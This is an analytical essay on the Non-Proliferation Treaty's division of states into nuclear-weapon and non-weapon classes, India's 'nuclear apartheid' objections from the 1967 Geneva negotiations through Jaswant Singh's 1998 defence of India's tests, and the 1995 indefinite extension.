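# The Non-Proliferation Treaty's Two Classes of States and the Charge of Nuclear Apartheid

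## How the treaty divides states into two classes

The main purpose of the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT) is to stop nuclear weapons from spreading to more states. It opened for signature on 1 July 1968 and entered into force on 5 March 1970. The Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *NPT Briefing Book 2026* (2026), a reference guide for diplomats, counts 191 parties, nearly every state. Five of them, the United States, Russia, the United Kingdom, France and China, hold nuclear weapons under the treaty because each had exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. All the others have undertaken never to acquire them. Diplomats call the two groups nuclear-weapon states and non-nuclear-weapon states, or weapon states and non-weapon states for short.

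India and other critics have called this arrangement nuclear apartheid, after the system of racial rule in South Africa. They charge that the treaty turned the distribution of power at one date into a permanent hierarchy, and that the states at the top have not kept their promise to negotiate disarmament. Defenders reply that everyone, including the states without nuclear weapons, is safer than if dozens of governments had them. A similar dispute could arise if governments agreed to freeze the training of AI systems at some date, because a few states would be ahead on that date and the rest behind.

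Both sides base their arguments on the same short text, a preamble and eleven articles. The United Nations Office for Disarmament Affairs publishes it in full on its page *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*.

### Who owes what

Under Article I, each weapon state promises not to transfer nuclear weapons, or control over them, "to any recipient whatsoever". It also promises not to help, encourage or induce any non-weapon state to make or acquire them. Because this second promise covers only non-weapon states, one weapon state may help another design and build its warheads. The negotiators intended this. The Center for Nonproliferation Studies recounts that the wording had to leave room for American and British collaboration on weapons, and for NATO's plans to hand American warheads to allies if war broke out. No clause explicitly forbids a weapon state from stationing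 its own weapons on the soil of a non-weapon state.

Under Article II, each non-weapon state undertakes not to receive nuclear weapons from anyone, not to manufacture or otherwise acquire them, and not to seek or accept help in making them. Most of the inequality comes from this article, because its ban on acquisition applies only to non-weapon states. No article grants the five weapon states a right to nuclear weapons, but they can build more warheads, or better ones, without breaching Article I or Article II. Those two articles deal only with the spread of weapons to new states, which specialists call horizontal proliferation, and not with the growth or improvement of existing arsenals, which they call vertical proliferation.

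The treaty also imposes unequal inspection duties. Article III requires each non-weapon state to accept safeguards, meaning accounting and inspection by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), on all uranium, plutonium and similar material in all its peaceful nuclear activities. The weapon states have no such duty, but like every other party, they must not export nuclear material to a non-weapon state unless safeguards will apply to it.

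America's industrial allies complained during the negotiations that inspecting them but not the weapon states might give the weapon states a commercial advantage. Later, the three weapon states then in the treaty offered parts of their civil industry for inspection, which the Center for Nonproliferation Studies describes as an exercise in "equality of misery". The offers were voluntary, so the legal difference remained. The 1971 inspection system concentrated on declared material, and by the 1980s most of the effort went to Canada, West Germany and Japan, none of which was by then likely to build a bomb.

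The next three articles come closer to treating the two classes alike. Article IV recognises an "inalienable right" of all parties to peaceful nuclear energy and commits them to exchange equipment and knowledge for it. Article V covers peaceful nuclear explosions, which some engineers in the 1960s seriously considered using for work such as digging canals. Non-weapon states may not carry out these explosions, but weapon states were to share the benefits with them at low cost. Article VI commits every party to pursue negotiations in good faith on ending the nuclear arms race and on disarmament. How much this requires of the weapon states is the most disputed question in the treaty.

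The Center for Nonproliferation Studies reads the treaty as a balance between three sets of commitments (non-proliferation, disarmament and peaceful technology) that left any party free to emphasize only one. Much of the later argument consists of governments doing this.

### The date, and how hard it is to change

Article IX, paragraph 3 separates the two classes by defining a weapon state as one that "has manufactured and exploded" a nuclear weapon or other nuclear explosive device before 1 January 1967. France first tested a nuclear weapon in 1960 and China in 1964, so both qualified.

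The treaty's definition of a nuclear-weapon state depends on a past act. Present possession, technical ability, size, and good behaviour do not matter. India exploded a device in 1974, too late to become a weapon state by doing so. Read literally, the definition would also keep a weapon state in the same class after it scrapped its last warhead. At their 2000 review conference, one of the meetings they normally hold every five years to assess the treaty, the parties reaffirmed that states outside it may join only as non-weapon states. The Center for Nonproliferation Studies reprints the statement.

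Several states that had possessed nuclear weapons, or come close to it, joined the treaty as non-nuclear-weapon states. South Africa dismantled a secret weapons programme, joined in 1991 and disclosed the details in 1993. Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine had Soviet strategic warheads on their territory when the Soviet Union broke up, and they joined in 1993 and 1994.

To move the cutoff date or add a deadline for disarmament, the parties would have to amend the treaty under Article VIII. Any party may propose an amendment, and the three depositary governments (the United States, Russia and Britain) must call a conference if a third of the parties request one. Approval requires a majority of all the parties (96 of 191), including every weapon state and every party on the IAEA's Board of Governors at the time. The same combination must then ratify the amendment before it takes effect, and it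 applies only to states that have ratified it.

Each of the five weapon states can therefore block an amendment at two stages. The clause is less one-sided than critics sometimes suggest, because non-weapon states on the IAEA board have the same power, and the five cannot rewrite the treaty in their own favour without a majority of the other parties. But the veto mostly benefits the weapon states, because they are content with the definition as it stands.

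Article X allows any party, in either class, to withdraw on three months' notice if it decides that "extraordinary events" related to the treaty's subject have jeopardised its supreme interests. The party must say what those events are. Withdrawal would not give a non-weapon state the status of the five, because it would end the state's duties under the treaty without changing Article IX's definition of a nuclear-weapon state.

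The second paragraph of Article X provided that, 25 years after the treaty entered into force, a conference would decide by a simple majority of the parties whether the treaty should continue indefinitely or for "an additional fixed period or periods". This was the only provision that let the non-weapon states use their greater numbers to settle a basic question about the treaty, with no veto for the five weapon states.

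### How the negotiators arrived at this text

Many informed people in the mid-1960s expected nuclear weapons to spread to any state able to build them. The Center for Nonproliferation Studies lists the states that observers thought could do so within ten years. Australia, Canada, West Germany, Italy and Japan were American allies. Sweden and Switzerland were armed neutrals. India, Israel, South Korea and Taiwan each had a dangerous neighbour. The two superpowers had their own reasons to prevent this spread. Washington feared that a nuclear-armed ally might drag it into a war, and Moscow could foresee several nuclear powers appearing along its borders.

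The first push, however, came from a small state, Ireland, which began to raise the matter in the UN General Assembly in 1958 under its foreign minister Frank Aiken. In 1961 the Assembly adopted what became known as the Irish resolution. It called for measures to prevent the transfer of nuclear weapons to additional countries, and for all states to refrain from transferring or acquiring them. The resolution already contained the outline of Articles I and II. Doyle notes in *European perspectives on the Non-Proliferation Treaty* that Ireland was later the first state to sign the treaty.

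The disarmament work plan of the early 1960s began with a ban on nuclear tests, followed by a halt in the production of fissile material for weapons and an agreement against the spread of weapons. The first two measures would have limited existing arsenals. However, the test-ban talks produced only the partial treaty of 1963, which left underground tests lawful, and negotiators shelved the production halt in 1964. The non-proliferation agreement, whose burden fell mainly on states without nuclear weapons, went forward. This sequence does not prove bad faith, since there were real obstacles to verifying the other two measures, but it explains why many governments wanted assurances about the rest of the plan before they signed.

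Those governments got a set of principles to appeal to. On 19 November 1965 the General Assembly adopted Resolution 2028, which the UN's library catalogues as the UN General Assembly's *Non-proliferation of nuclear weapons* (1966). It laid down five guidelines for the negotiation:

- The treaty should have no loopholes through which any state, with or without the weapons, could spread them in any form.
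- It should contain an acceptable balance between the responsibilities and obligations of the two groups of states.
- It should be a step towards general and complete disarmament, and nuclear disarmament in particular.
- Its provisions should be workable enough to make it effective.
- It should leave groups of states free to set up zones without nuclear weapons in their own regions.

Critics have measured the treaty against the second and third guidelines ever since.

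The treaty was drafted in Geneva, in a committee of eighteen nations co-chaired by the United States and the Soviet Union. France held a seat but did not take part, and the United Nations yearbook for 1967 records that all the other members did. The superpowers settled the wording of Articles I and II between themselves early in 1967. They submitted a draft to the committee on 24 August, and the State Department instructed American embassies to seek other governments' support for it "at the highest level deemed appropriate", according to a message in the National Security Archive.

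Negotiators did not settle the question of inspection until early 1968, because the western European states already had a common inspection body, which the Soviet Union regarded as self-policing. India and Mexico pressed for a ranked list of disarmament steps, starting with a test ban. They got something like it in the preamble, which imposes no duty by itself.

According to the Center for Nonproliferation Studies, the debate over the treaty's review and duration clauses took place almost entirely between the United States and its allies, chiefly West Germany and Italy. The allies doubted that American protection would last and did not want to renounce the bomb for ever, so they asked for a right to leave at fixed intervals, with continued membership dependent on a positive decision each time. Washington and Moscow both thought this would weaken the treaty. The compromise was a review conference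 after five years, with the possibility of others to follow, and a decision on duration after 25. The non-aligned states, which belonged to neither superpower's alliance, later came to treat these clauses as a way to press for disarmament.

The non-aligned states had asked, unsuccessfully, for a binding promise in the treaty that the weapon states would never attack them with nuclear weapons and would come to their aid if anyone else did. The United States and its allies could not accept the first half because NATO's doctrine allowed for first use of nuclear weapons in Europe, and the second half implied an open-ended commitment. The weapon states offered Security Council Resolution 255 as a partial substitute.

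In June 1968 the General Assembly commended the treaty by 95 votes to 4, with 21 abstentions. According to the roll call the IAEA printed, Albania, Cuba, Tanzania and Zambia voted against. India, France, Argentina, Brazil and Spain abstained, as did thirteen African states. Pakistan, Israel, South Africa and China voted in favour. The government in Taipei then held China's seat.

Of the 25 states that withheld their vote, all but India have since joined the treaty. Pakistan and Israel voted yes but have never joined.

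### Who is in and who is out

Membership grew slowly, from 97 parties at the end of 1975 to 141 at the end of 1990, according to the Center for Nonproliferation Studies. West Germany, Italy and Japan, whose doubts had shaped the text, joined in 1975 and 1976. Today only India, Pakistan, Israel and South Sudan have never joined, and South Sudan has existed only since 2011. India and Pakistan have tested nuclear weapons openly, while Israel neither confirms nor denies that it has them. These three could join only as non-weapon states, so they would have to give up their arsenals first.

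North Korea's status under the treaty is disputed. It joined in December 1985. The Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Inventory of International Nonproliferation Organizations and Regimes* (2011) records that on 12 March 1993 it announced that it would withdraw, citing its supreme national interests. It suspended the notice that June, one day before the three months ran out. On 10 January 2003 it announced its withdrawal again and maintained that it needed to give only one more day of notice, because the other days had already passed in 1993. Other parties have never agreed on whether that was valid. The current count of 191 parties includes North Korea, with a note that its withdrawal "remains legally contested". It has tested nuclear weapons since 2006, but under Article IX it is a non-weapon state whether or not its withdrawal was valid.

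France and China also joined late, in 1992, but the cutoff date had placed both among the nuclear-weapon states. According to the Center for Nonproliferation Studies, both saw the negotiations as partly an attempt to roll back their newly acquired status. That may explain why they stayed out of the talks, but it cannot explain a 24-year delay in joining, because the finished treaty recognised the status they feared losing.

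France's UN delegate, Armand Bérard, told the General Assembly on 12 June 1968 that the real issue was effective nuclear disarmament. He said France would not sign the treaty but would behave exactly as the parties did, according to an account of the speech in the University of Maryland's digital archive. The Los Angeles Times' *After 2 Decades, France to Sign Nuclear Weapons Pact* (1991) attributed the two decades of refusal to France's attachment to an independent nuclear force. France lost little by staying out, since it kept its weapons either way.

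France's position changed with the end of the Cold War and the Gulf War of 1991, which exposed Iraq's secret weapons programme. On 3 June 1991, President François Mitterrand announced that France would join the treaty as part of a wider arms control plan. The French Senate's report on the accession bill discussed the decision under the heading "an essentially political gesture". The report's outline also points to one practical concession on exports. France accepted the rule, which it had earlier rejected, that a customer must put all its nuclear activities under safeguards.

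The French decision left China as the only one of the five that had not agreed to join. In August Premier Li Peng announced that China had agreed in principle. He said the reason was to promote the complete prohibition and destruction of nuclear weapons, according to the Los Angeles Times' *China Agrees to Sign Global Nuclear Treaty*. China acceded on 9 March 1992 and France on 3 August, according to the UK Parliament's *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty* (1992). Neither had to give up warheads or admit inspectors to join. Their new legal obligations were modest. They could not transfer nuclear weapons, and they had to control exports and comply with Article VI.

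### The decision of 1995

Twenty-five years after the treaty entered into force, the parties met in New York to use the majority clause in Article X. On 11 May 1995 they decided, without a vote, that the treaty "shall continue in force indefinitely". The decision records that a majority supported this outcome, which was all the article required.

The treaty's parties adopted the indefinite extension alongside two other decisions and a resolution, all reprinted by the Center for Nonproliferation Studies. One decision strengthened the review process, with conferences continuing every five years and preparatory meetings held in each of the three years before. The other set out principles and objectives, including a treaty banning all nuclear tests by 1996, immediate negotiations on ending the production of fissile material for weapons, and "systematic and progressive efforts" by the weapon states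 to reduce their arsenals. The resolution, which Russia, Britain and the United States sponsored, called for a Middle East free of weapons of mass destruction.

Diplomats treat these texts as a package, and politically they were one, but the legal link between them is loose. The preamble to the extension decision emphasises the other two, but the operative sentence sets no condition, so the treaty would remain in force indefinitely even if the weapon states missed a target.

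Critics of the May 1995 decision to extend the treaty indefinitely argue that it gave away the only strong leverage the non-weapon states had. A majority of the parties could instead have extended the treaty for a fixed period, such as another 25 years, or for a series of five-year terms, and made each renewal depend on progress towards disarmament. The five weapon states could not have blocked that choice, although they can block any amendment. The extension clause could be used only once, so restoring it would take an amendment under Article VIII, with the consent of all five.

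The non-nuclear states did lose leverage when the treaty was extended indefinitely in 1995, but the loss is easy to overstate. Threatening to let the treaty lapse is risky, since a lapse would release a state's neighbours from Article II too. It is not obvious that Egypt or Indonesia would have been safer in 2020 if the treaty had expired. Even if states never let the treaty lapse, the prospect of a difficult vote every few years might have made promises like those of 1995 harder to neglect.

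Only the review conference remains, and it is a weak substitute. The Acronym Institute, a British disarmament research group, judged soon after the 1995 meeting that even there the review had failed while the extension succeeded. The parties seek consensus on a final document, so any one of them can block it. They last agreed on a substantive text in 2010. The 2015 and 2022 conferences produced none. *Cracks in the Foundation of the NPT* (Kimball, 2026) reports that the parties in New York this spring could not agree even on a very modest draft that would have reaffirmed the 1995 decisions. The conference's president, Do Hung Viet, called a third failure "disastrous for this regime" (quoted in *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes*, Arms Control Today, 2026). On 22 May he closed the conference without putting the final draft to a vote.

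## India's case against the treaty

India never joined the treaty, so it has had no vote on extending or reviewing it. But it sat on the Geneva committee that negotiated the text, and its delegates spent nearly three years there explaining their objections. Most of the objections were precise, and the delegates proposed replacement wording for several of them.

India had wanted a non-proliferation treaty. On 10 October 1964, six days before China's first nuclear test, India's representative at the United Nations asked the General Assembly to put non-proliferation on its agenda, according to *NPT@50*, a brief from the Indian defence research institute IDSA. China had defeated India in a border war two years earlier.

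By 11 April 1968, India had publicly called the draft treaty discriminatory on several grounds, which M. A. Husain, then its delegate at Geneva, listed in *NPT and Security Assurances* (1968). India objected that the draft did not stop vertical proliferation, had no purposeful link to disarmament, and would hamper peaceful nuclear work in the non-weapon states and impose inspection on them. Its delegates also complained that nobody had offered credible protection against a nuclear neighbour.

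### A ban on manufacture for everyone

V. C. Trivedi, Husain's predecessor, made most of this case. When the committee took up the treaty in 1965, he compared the proposal to a seventeenth-century Indian emperor who banned drinking while being a drunkard himself (Weiss 2010, *India and the NPT*). Taken alone, the comparison is only a charge of hypocrisy, since drink may be bad for the emperor's subjects even if he drinks. Trivedi also made a better argument, about causes.

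According to the Eighteen-Nation Committee on Disarmament's *Final Verbatim Record of the Three Hundred and Eighth Meeting* (1967), Trivedi argued on 27 June 1967 that a treaty binding only the unarmed states would not work. He reasoned that states wanted the bomb because other states had it and kept making more, so vertical proliferation drove horizontal proliferation, and a treaty had to stop both. Other governments tended to hear India's demand for balanced obligations as a request for disarmament in return for a signature. Trivedi rejected this reading, telling the other delegates, "Nobody wants any compensation."

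Trivedi supported this with history on 28 September, in a speech recorded in the Eighteen-Nation Committee on Disarmament's *Final Verbatim Record of the Three Hundred and Thirty-Fourth Meeting* (1967). In the 1950s the British and French delegates, Anthony Nutting and Jules Moch, had argued that only a halt in weapons production could prevent the spread of weapons. Trivedi said that the first British, French and Chinese tests, in 1952, 1960 and 1964, had proved them right. The British test does not support him, because it came before Nutting spoke in March 1956. The French and Chinese tests fit the prediction, but they do not show that either country would have held back if the superpowers had stopped production. Trivedi was more convincing when he pointed out that the United States itself had until recently wanted a halt in the production of material for weapons to come before a ban on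 their spread, which was the order India was asking for.

Trivedi called such a halt "non-armament" to distinguish making no more weapons from disarmament, which means giving them up. He proposed that under Article II every party should undertake "henceforth not to manufacture or otherwise acquire nuclear weapons", with no mention of two classes. The five nuclear-weapon states would have kept the warheads they had, and Trivedi conceded that his version would freeze the nuclear threat at its existing level without removing it.

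In 1967 India was asking for one rule for every state, a halt to the production of nuclear weapons. That rule would have left the United States with thousands of warheads and India with none, so the demand was more modest than the word "apartheid" suggests. It was also harder to answer than a call for abolition, which a defender of the treaty could fairly say nobody was going to carry out in 1967. The practical objections to a production halt were that someone would have had to verify it and that France and China were not negotiating.

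When other delegates told India to be realistic, Trivedi replied that realism applied to everybody. If the weapon states would never accept limits on their own production, he said, the non-aligned states could hardly be expected to welcome a treaty that left them less secure. As a forecast this was mostly wrong, since nearly all the non-aligned states eventually joined. But joining does not show that they thought the treaty fair, since a state may sign an unequal treaty because the alternative is worse.

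On disarmament itself, India asked for surprisingly little. Trivedi said the ideal would be a specific programme in the treaty, but he recognised that the weapon states would not consider one, so he asked for a separate article affirming their "solemn resolve" to undertake meaningful measures, with a link to the review conference. The final text does have a separate article, Article VI, which is arguably stronger than a statement of resolve because the parties undertake to negotiate. India still dismissed it in 1968 as an "imperfect obligation with no sanction behind it" (quoted by IDSA) and complained that the treaty set no time limit for ending the growth of arsenals or eliminating them. These criticisms are fair, but they would also have applied to the article Trivedi had proposed. The request that the weapon states had refused outright was the common ban on manufacture.

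### Inspectors and guarantees

India took a similar position on inspection. Trivedi said that India would accept any controls, however extensive, that applied to all states. If the draft of Article III singled out the non-weapon states, he said, the solution was to delete those words. He added that states with nuclear weapons should be under more suspicion than states without them.

He preferred a narrower system, which would leave mines, fuel factories and reactors alone and control the plants that produce weapon-grade material, including those that separate plutonium from spent fuel. India had a separation plant operating at Trombay, near Mumbai, by 1964, so the proposal would have opened India's most sensitive site to inspectors.

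The strength of the objection to unequal inspections depends on the treaty's ban on making weapons. If every state had promised to stop making them, inspectors would have needed to check every state, and exempting five would have made no sense. But the treaty allows those five to go on making weapons, so inspecting their civil reactors would prove little about their military plans and would only spread the commercial burden more evenly. Anyone who accepts the unequal ban has therefore already accepted most of the reason for the unequal inspections.

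Trivedi had another complaint about inspection, independent of the manufacturing ban. The draft provided no way to check whether weapon states were keeping their promise not to transfer weapons. He was thinking of China, which had declared its complete opposition to any such treaty and spoke of nuclear weapons as an encouragement to revolutionary peoples. India feared that China would transfer weapons to one of India's neighbours. Three decades later, India's government accused China of having helped Pakistan get the bomb in this way, and by then China had joined the treaty.

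Concern about China also drove India's argument over security guarantees. "Security assurances or guarantees are not the same thing as security," Trivedi told the committee. He argued that the threat came from the arsenals, so stopping their growth should come before promises about their use. India still sought such promises, and in April 1967 L. K. Jha, the prime minister's secretary, went to Moscow, Washington and London to ask for them. The weapon states eventually offered Resolution 255, but tied it to signing the treaty.

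A speaker in the Lok Sabha, the lower house, was blunter that July (Parliament of India, 1967). He said that the cutoff date would make China a nuclear state, and that India objected to this distinction between "privileged and non-privileged nations". China, which had defeated India in 1962, would hold a legal status that India could never obtain.

India's public position was that its objections to the treaty did not mean it wanted a bomb. In May 1966, the minister Swaran Singh said that world disarmament would serve India's security better than weapons of its own (Parliament of India, 1966). China announced its first hydrogen bomb on 17 June 1967. Ten days later, Trivedi told the Geneva committee that India's policy had not changed, and that it was illogical to assume that a state that refused a discriminatory treaty must be asking for nuclear weapons.

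### "Atomic apartheid"

The comparison with apartheid arose from the dispute over peaceful nuclear explosions. Earlier American and Soviet drafts had covered only weapons, but the August 1967 draft also barred non-weapon states from building nuclear explosive devices for civil engineering. The United States proposed to provide such explosions to them commercially. India called such proposals "atomic apartheid" and an "atomic commercial super-monopoly".

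It is uncertain who said it first. IDSA credits Husain with both expressions and cites two meetings of the Geneva committee (ENDC/PV.298 and ENDC/PV.370), without saying which expression comes from which meeting. Other writers name Trivedi as the speaker at the earlier meeting. The Eighteen-Nation Committee on Disarmament's *Final verbatim record of the 298th meeting* (1967) is dated 23 May 1967, and Trivedi held India's seat that spring and summer. He reported home from the committee on 28 February in a telegram, published as *Telegram from Ambassador Trivedi on Eighteen Nation Committee on Disarmament* (Trivedi, 1967). On 27 June he referred to a statement he had made there on 8 June.

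Husain appears as India's delegate in the Eighteen-Nation Committee on Disarmament's *Final Verbatim Record of the Three Hundred and Seventy-Third Meeting* (1968), dated 5 March, a week after the 27 February meeting that IDSA cites. Trivedi also spoke of a "super-commercial monopoly" in September 1967, very close to one of the expressions that IDSA attributes to Husain. Most likely, Trivedi spoke in May 1967 and Husain in February 1968, but this is an inference from who held the seat, and it does not settle which man coined the phrase.

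Weiss records that in 1956, when governments were drafting the statute of the IAEA, India's chief nuclear scientist, Homi Bhabha, warned of a world divided into atomic "haves" and "have-nots" under the agency's domination. He was resisting controls on plutonium and natural uranium. In March 1967, Foreign Minister M. C. Chagla told the Lok Sabha, in a statement also printed by the Parliament of India (1967), that the treaty must not impede nuclear science in developing countries, where the need was greatest. In both years, India's complaint was that rich states would use the fear of weapons to keep a promising industry to themselves.

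The famous apartheid phrase thus came from the weakest of India's objections at Geneva, its objection to the ban on peaceful nuclear explosions. A device that can dig a canal can also destroy a city, and a state that has exploded one has learned most of what it needs to build a weapon. Trivedi offered international regulation to prevent countries from stockpiling weapons while they researched peaceful devices. Inspectors might have been able to count the devices, but the state would still have had the knowledge it gained from developing them. Husain himself privately called the distinction between the two kinds of explosive "scientifically untenable" in April 1968.

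### From the 1974 test to the test-ban refusal

India acted on the distinction between peaceful and military nuclear explosions anyway. On 18 May 1974 it exploded a nuclear device under the Rajasthan desert, and two hours later Foreign Secretary Kewal Singh told the American chargé d'affaires, David Schneider, that it was a peaceful explosion for purposes such as mining and earth moving. The American reply, quoted in Sarkar's *India's Nuclear Limbo as a Normative Challenge to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Regime* (2012), was that the United States "did not believe it possible to distinguish" the two kinds of explosion. The two governments repeated these positions whenever they discussed the test.

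India's legal defence was sound with respect to treaties. The partial test ban of 1963, which India had signed, allowed underground explosions, and India had never signed the NPT. It is less clear that India kept to its supply agreements. The plutonium for the test is thought to have come from CIRUS, a research reactor that Canada had supplied and that used American heavy water. The United States had warned in 1970 that it would not regard explosives made with CIRUS plutonium as peaceful research, and after the test the State Department said that India's use of the heavy water had violated the terms of supply.

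The superpowers then strengthened India's complaint. In 1976 they signed a treaty on their own peaceful explosions that allowed blasts of up to 150 kilotons, more than ten times the 12 kilotons India reported for its test. They also stated in it that the technology of a peaceful device was not essentially different from that of a weapon. Sarkar reads the treaty as reserving such explosions for the superpowers, which it largely did. Their position was less inconsistent than it looks, because a state with thousands of warheads gains no new capability from a peaceful blast, but a state with none gains a great deal from its first. India also argued in 1977 that the benefits promised in Article V should go to all members of the IAEA. This claim was weak because India had declined to accept the article's conditions.

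India built no arsenal for years after the test, which Sarkar argues undermined the assumption that any state able to make the bomb will do so. In 1988 Prime Minister Rajiv Gandhi proposed a phased programme for the complete elimination of nuclear weapons. India had earlier called for a test ban in 1954, a non-discriminatory non-proliferation treaty in 1965, a treaty against the use of nuclear weapons in 1978 and a freeze in 1982. The 1988 plan asked the weapon states for an actual disarmament programme, which went well beyond what Trivedi had thought negotiable in 1967. They did not take it up. Sarkar dates India's decision to begin a weapons programme to roughly 1988 or 1989, so India seems to have made that decision at about the time of Gandhi's proposal.

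In 1996 India refused to sign the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty, although it had been the first country to propose such a ban. In *Against Nuclear Apartheid*, Jaswant Singh (1998), an adviser to the Indian prime minister, wrote that India refused because the five weapon states had already conducted more than 2,000 tests and the ban, which was not linked to disarmament, would ratify their lead. He added that India said for the first time in these talks that the nuclear question was a matter of its national security.

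Singh also objected to a clause that kept the ban from entering into force until India and 43 other named states had joined it. He called the clause coercive and a breach of the rule that a treaty cannot bind a state without its consent. The legal objection fails because the clause placed no duty on India and gave it the power to stop the ban from taking effect. The complaint about timing is stronger, because a ban on testing is least restrictive for states that have finished testing. India's own conduct supports this complaint. After carrying out five explosions in May 1998, it declared a voluntary moratorium, and Singh wrote that India already subscribed to the substance of the test ban.

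### Jaswant Singh's argument

Singh defended those tests in a *Foreign Affairs* essay a few months later. In 1967 the charge of apartheid had concerned canals and oil wells, but Singh applied it to national security. He wrote that most countries were protected by nuclear weapons, either their own or an ally's, and that only Africa and southern Asia lay outside this protection. He called these "differentiated standards of national security" a sort of international nuclear apartheid.

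Singh divides states differently from the treaty. Canada, West Germany and Japan had all joined as non-weapon states, but his map puts them on the privileged side because the United States protects them. The map is also rough, since it shows all of Latin America as covered and leaves out the Middle East. His grievance about protection would remain even if the treaty had no cutoff date, so connecting it to the NPT requires a separate argument.

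Singh supplies one, though he scatters it over several pages. It can be set out as follows:

- Every state's security counts equally.
- The weapon states keep nuclear weapons because they believe that deterrence makes them secure.
- Deterrence would work as well for other states as it does for them.
- Therefore either all states should disarm, or all may deter.
- The weapon states have refused to disarm.
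- Therefore India may deter.

In the essay, Singh makes the claim that deterrence would work equally well elsewhere only as a question: if it works in the West, "by what reasoning will it not work in India?" His main evidence that the weapon states refused to disarm is the treaty's indefinite extension in 1995, which he believed had legitimised the five arsenals for ever. He wrote that India could have lived with an untested option in a world that had not formally approved nuclear weapons. This overstates what the parties decided, because they also extended Article VI, which covers disarmament. His political reading was still reasonable, since the weapon states had secured a permanent treaty without accepting a date for disarmament.

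The argument works as an attack on the weapon states' reasoning. A government that calls its own bomb indispensable and India's bomb senseless owes an explanation of the difference, and the date of a first test does not explain it. But the argument relies on the weapon states' own premise about deterrence, without showing that deterrence makes anyone safer. Singh himself says that a world without nuclear weapons would be safer for all. A reader who thinks the five are wrong about deterrence can accept that all states count equally and conclude that India made the same mistake by testing.

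Another possible answer to Singh's question is that deterrence is more reliable when each side's forces can survive a first strike and when distance leaves time to check a false alarm. India and Pakistan share a long border and have fought over it. This argument concerns geography and forces, not the relative worth of Indian and American lives. But it is a poor defence of the treaty, because Article IX's definition of a weapon state does not test for stable deterrence. The Soviet Union and China also shared a long border and fought on it in 1969, and both qualified as weapon states.

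### Whether the choice is so stark

Singh's conclusion assumes that only two arrangements are acceptable, one in which no state has nuclear weapons and one in which any state may have them. India's own proposals show that there are others. Trivedi proposed that all states stop production together, which would have left existing arsenals in place but allowed no new ones. Rajiv Gandhi's plan would have dismantled arsenals in phases over some years, and nobody in New Delhi thought that this entitled every state to build one in the meantime.

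Another possibility is a shared guarantee, like those that gave Japan and West Germany nuclear protection without nuclear weapons of their own. Singh's complaint about India's exclusion makes sense only if he thought such protection was worth something. He would answer that India sought guarantees in the 1960s and found none. That is true, but India's refusal to join either bloc was part of the reason, and Singh describes non-alignment as a choice. If this is why India needed a bomb, its case rests much more on its particular situation than on the principle that all states count equally.

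Equality could even be a reason to oppose new arsenals. If each one increases the danger of nuclear war for everybody, someone who gives every state's security equal weight could prefer five arsenals to fifty, as long as five was the lowest achievable number. Singh does not consider this argument. To answer it, he would have to show either that more arsenals do not mean more danger or that fairness matters enough to justify the extra risk.

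Singh's argument may also permit too much. If every state may have a nuclear deterrent, so may Pakistan, which tested its own weapons on 28 and 30 May 1998, a fortnight after India. Singh acknowledges that Pakistan is now a weapon state, yet much of his essay protests against the spread of nuclear and missile technology to India's neighbourhood, which he treats as a reason for India's tests. He can consistently complain that China broke its promise under Article I if it helped Pakistan, but not that Pakistan has a deterrent, because Pakistan's security counts equally and Pakistan faces a larger neighbour with the bomb.

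Singh's essay suggests two ways to limit which states may have nuclear weapons, and both create problems for his argument. One is to allow them only to states under unusual threat. He writes that India is the only country sandwiched between two nuclear powers, but Mongolia, a non-weapon state under the treaty, lies between Russia and China. Even with a better test of danger, this rule would also allow Pakistan, and probably several states in the Middle East, to have the weapons. The other way is to rely on good conduct. Singh says no country has shown restraint like India's in the 24 years between its first test and its second round of tests. But allowing responsible states to have the bomb would again divide the world into two classes. Somebody would also have to decide which states are responsible, and the weapon states have always thought that they are.

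### India's own answer

Singh answered the charge that India had given up its principles by saying that it would hold its weapons differently from the other five nuclear powers. He said India would use them only in self-defence and would not engage in an arms race. It offered to sign no-first-use agreements with any country or group of countries. It was also willing to make its test moratorium legally binding and to negotiate a ban on producing fissile material for weapons. India would continue to call for a convention to eliminate nuclear weapons, a commitment Singh called "the defining difference" between India and the other nuclear powers.

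On this account, India still preferred that no state have nuclear weapons, and it armed itself because the others would not agree. That position is coherent, just as a person can want a general rule against guns and still buy one while the neighbours keep theirs. It is weaker as a reply to the problem of other states acquiring nuclear weapons, because Pakistan, Iran or North Korea could say the same, and a government can withdraw a promise not to strike first. India's assurances about how it would behave with nuclear weapons also do not address who may have them, which was the subject of the dispute over the treaty.

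Singh wrote that nuclear-weapon status is "an objective reality", not something for others to confer. This is a good reply to a treaty that defines the status by a date in 1967, and it explains why India saw no need for Article IX's permission in 1998. By this reasoning, any state that manages to test a weapon also acquires the same standing as India.

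## The charge as made by other governments and by scholars

Hamidi (2019), in *Law as discursive resource*, confirms that it was Trivedi who said at the Geneva meeting of May 1967 that countries with civil nuclear programmes "can tolerate a nuclear weapons apartheid, but not an atomic apartheid" in their economic development. The remark shows that he was willing, at least for the sake of the contrast, to live with five states having the bomb.

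Governments and scholars have since used the phrase "nuclear apartheid" to make three claims. Some say that every state is entitled to the same security, or the same technology, as the five weapon states. Others say that nobody, including the five, should have nuclear weapons. A third group, mostly scholars, says that the line between trusted and distrusted states continues the racial order of the colonial empires. Someone could hold all three views, but they call for different remedies.

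The charge had very different meanings in Indian comment on the civil nuclear agreement that India and the United States announced in 2005. *The search for a scientific temper* (2010), a study of India's nuclear policy and identity, cites a 2005 column by Praful Bidwai titled "Sanctifying atomic apartheid" and a 2008 headline in *The Hindu*, "Accord will help end nuclear apartheid". Both could be right, because an agreement that opened nuclear trade to India would reduce the inequality India faced but leave the hierarchy in place for everyone else.

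### Equal security and equal technology

China's government made the argument from equality before the treaty existed. When it tested its first bomb in October 1964, it announced that it was breaking the nuclear monopoly of the existing powers. It promised never to use nuclear weapons first and called for a world summit to prohibit them completely. The best case for its position comes from the 1950s, when the United States hinted at nuclear attacks on China during the Korean War and the Taiwan Strait crisis of 1955. The nuclear monopoly let the United States make such threats at little risk, because China could not reply in kind. But China's test ended the monopoly only for China, which became one of the five nuclear-weapon states the treaty recognizes. The treaty, which China joined in 1992, protects its position against India.

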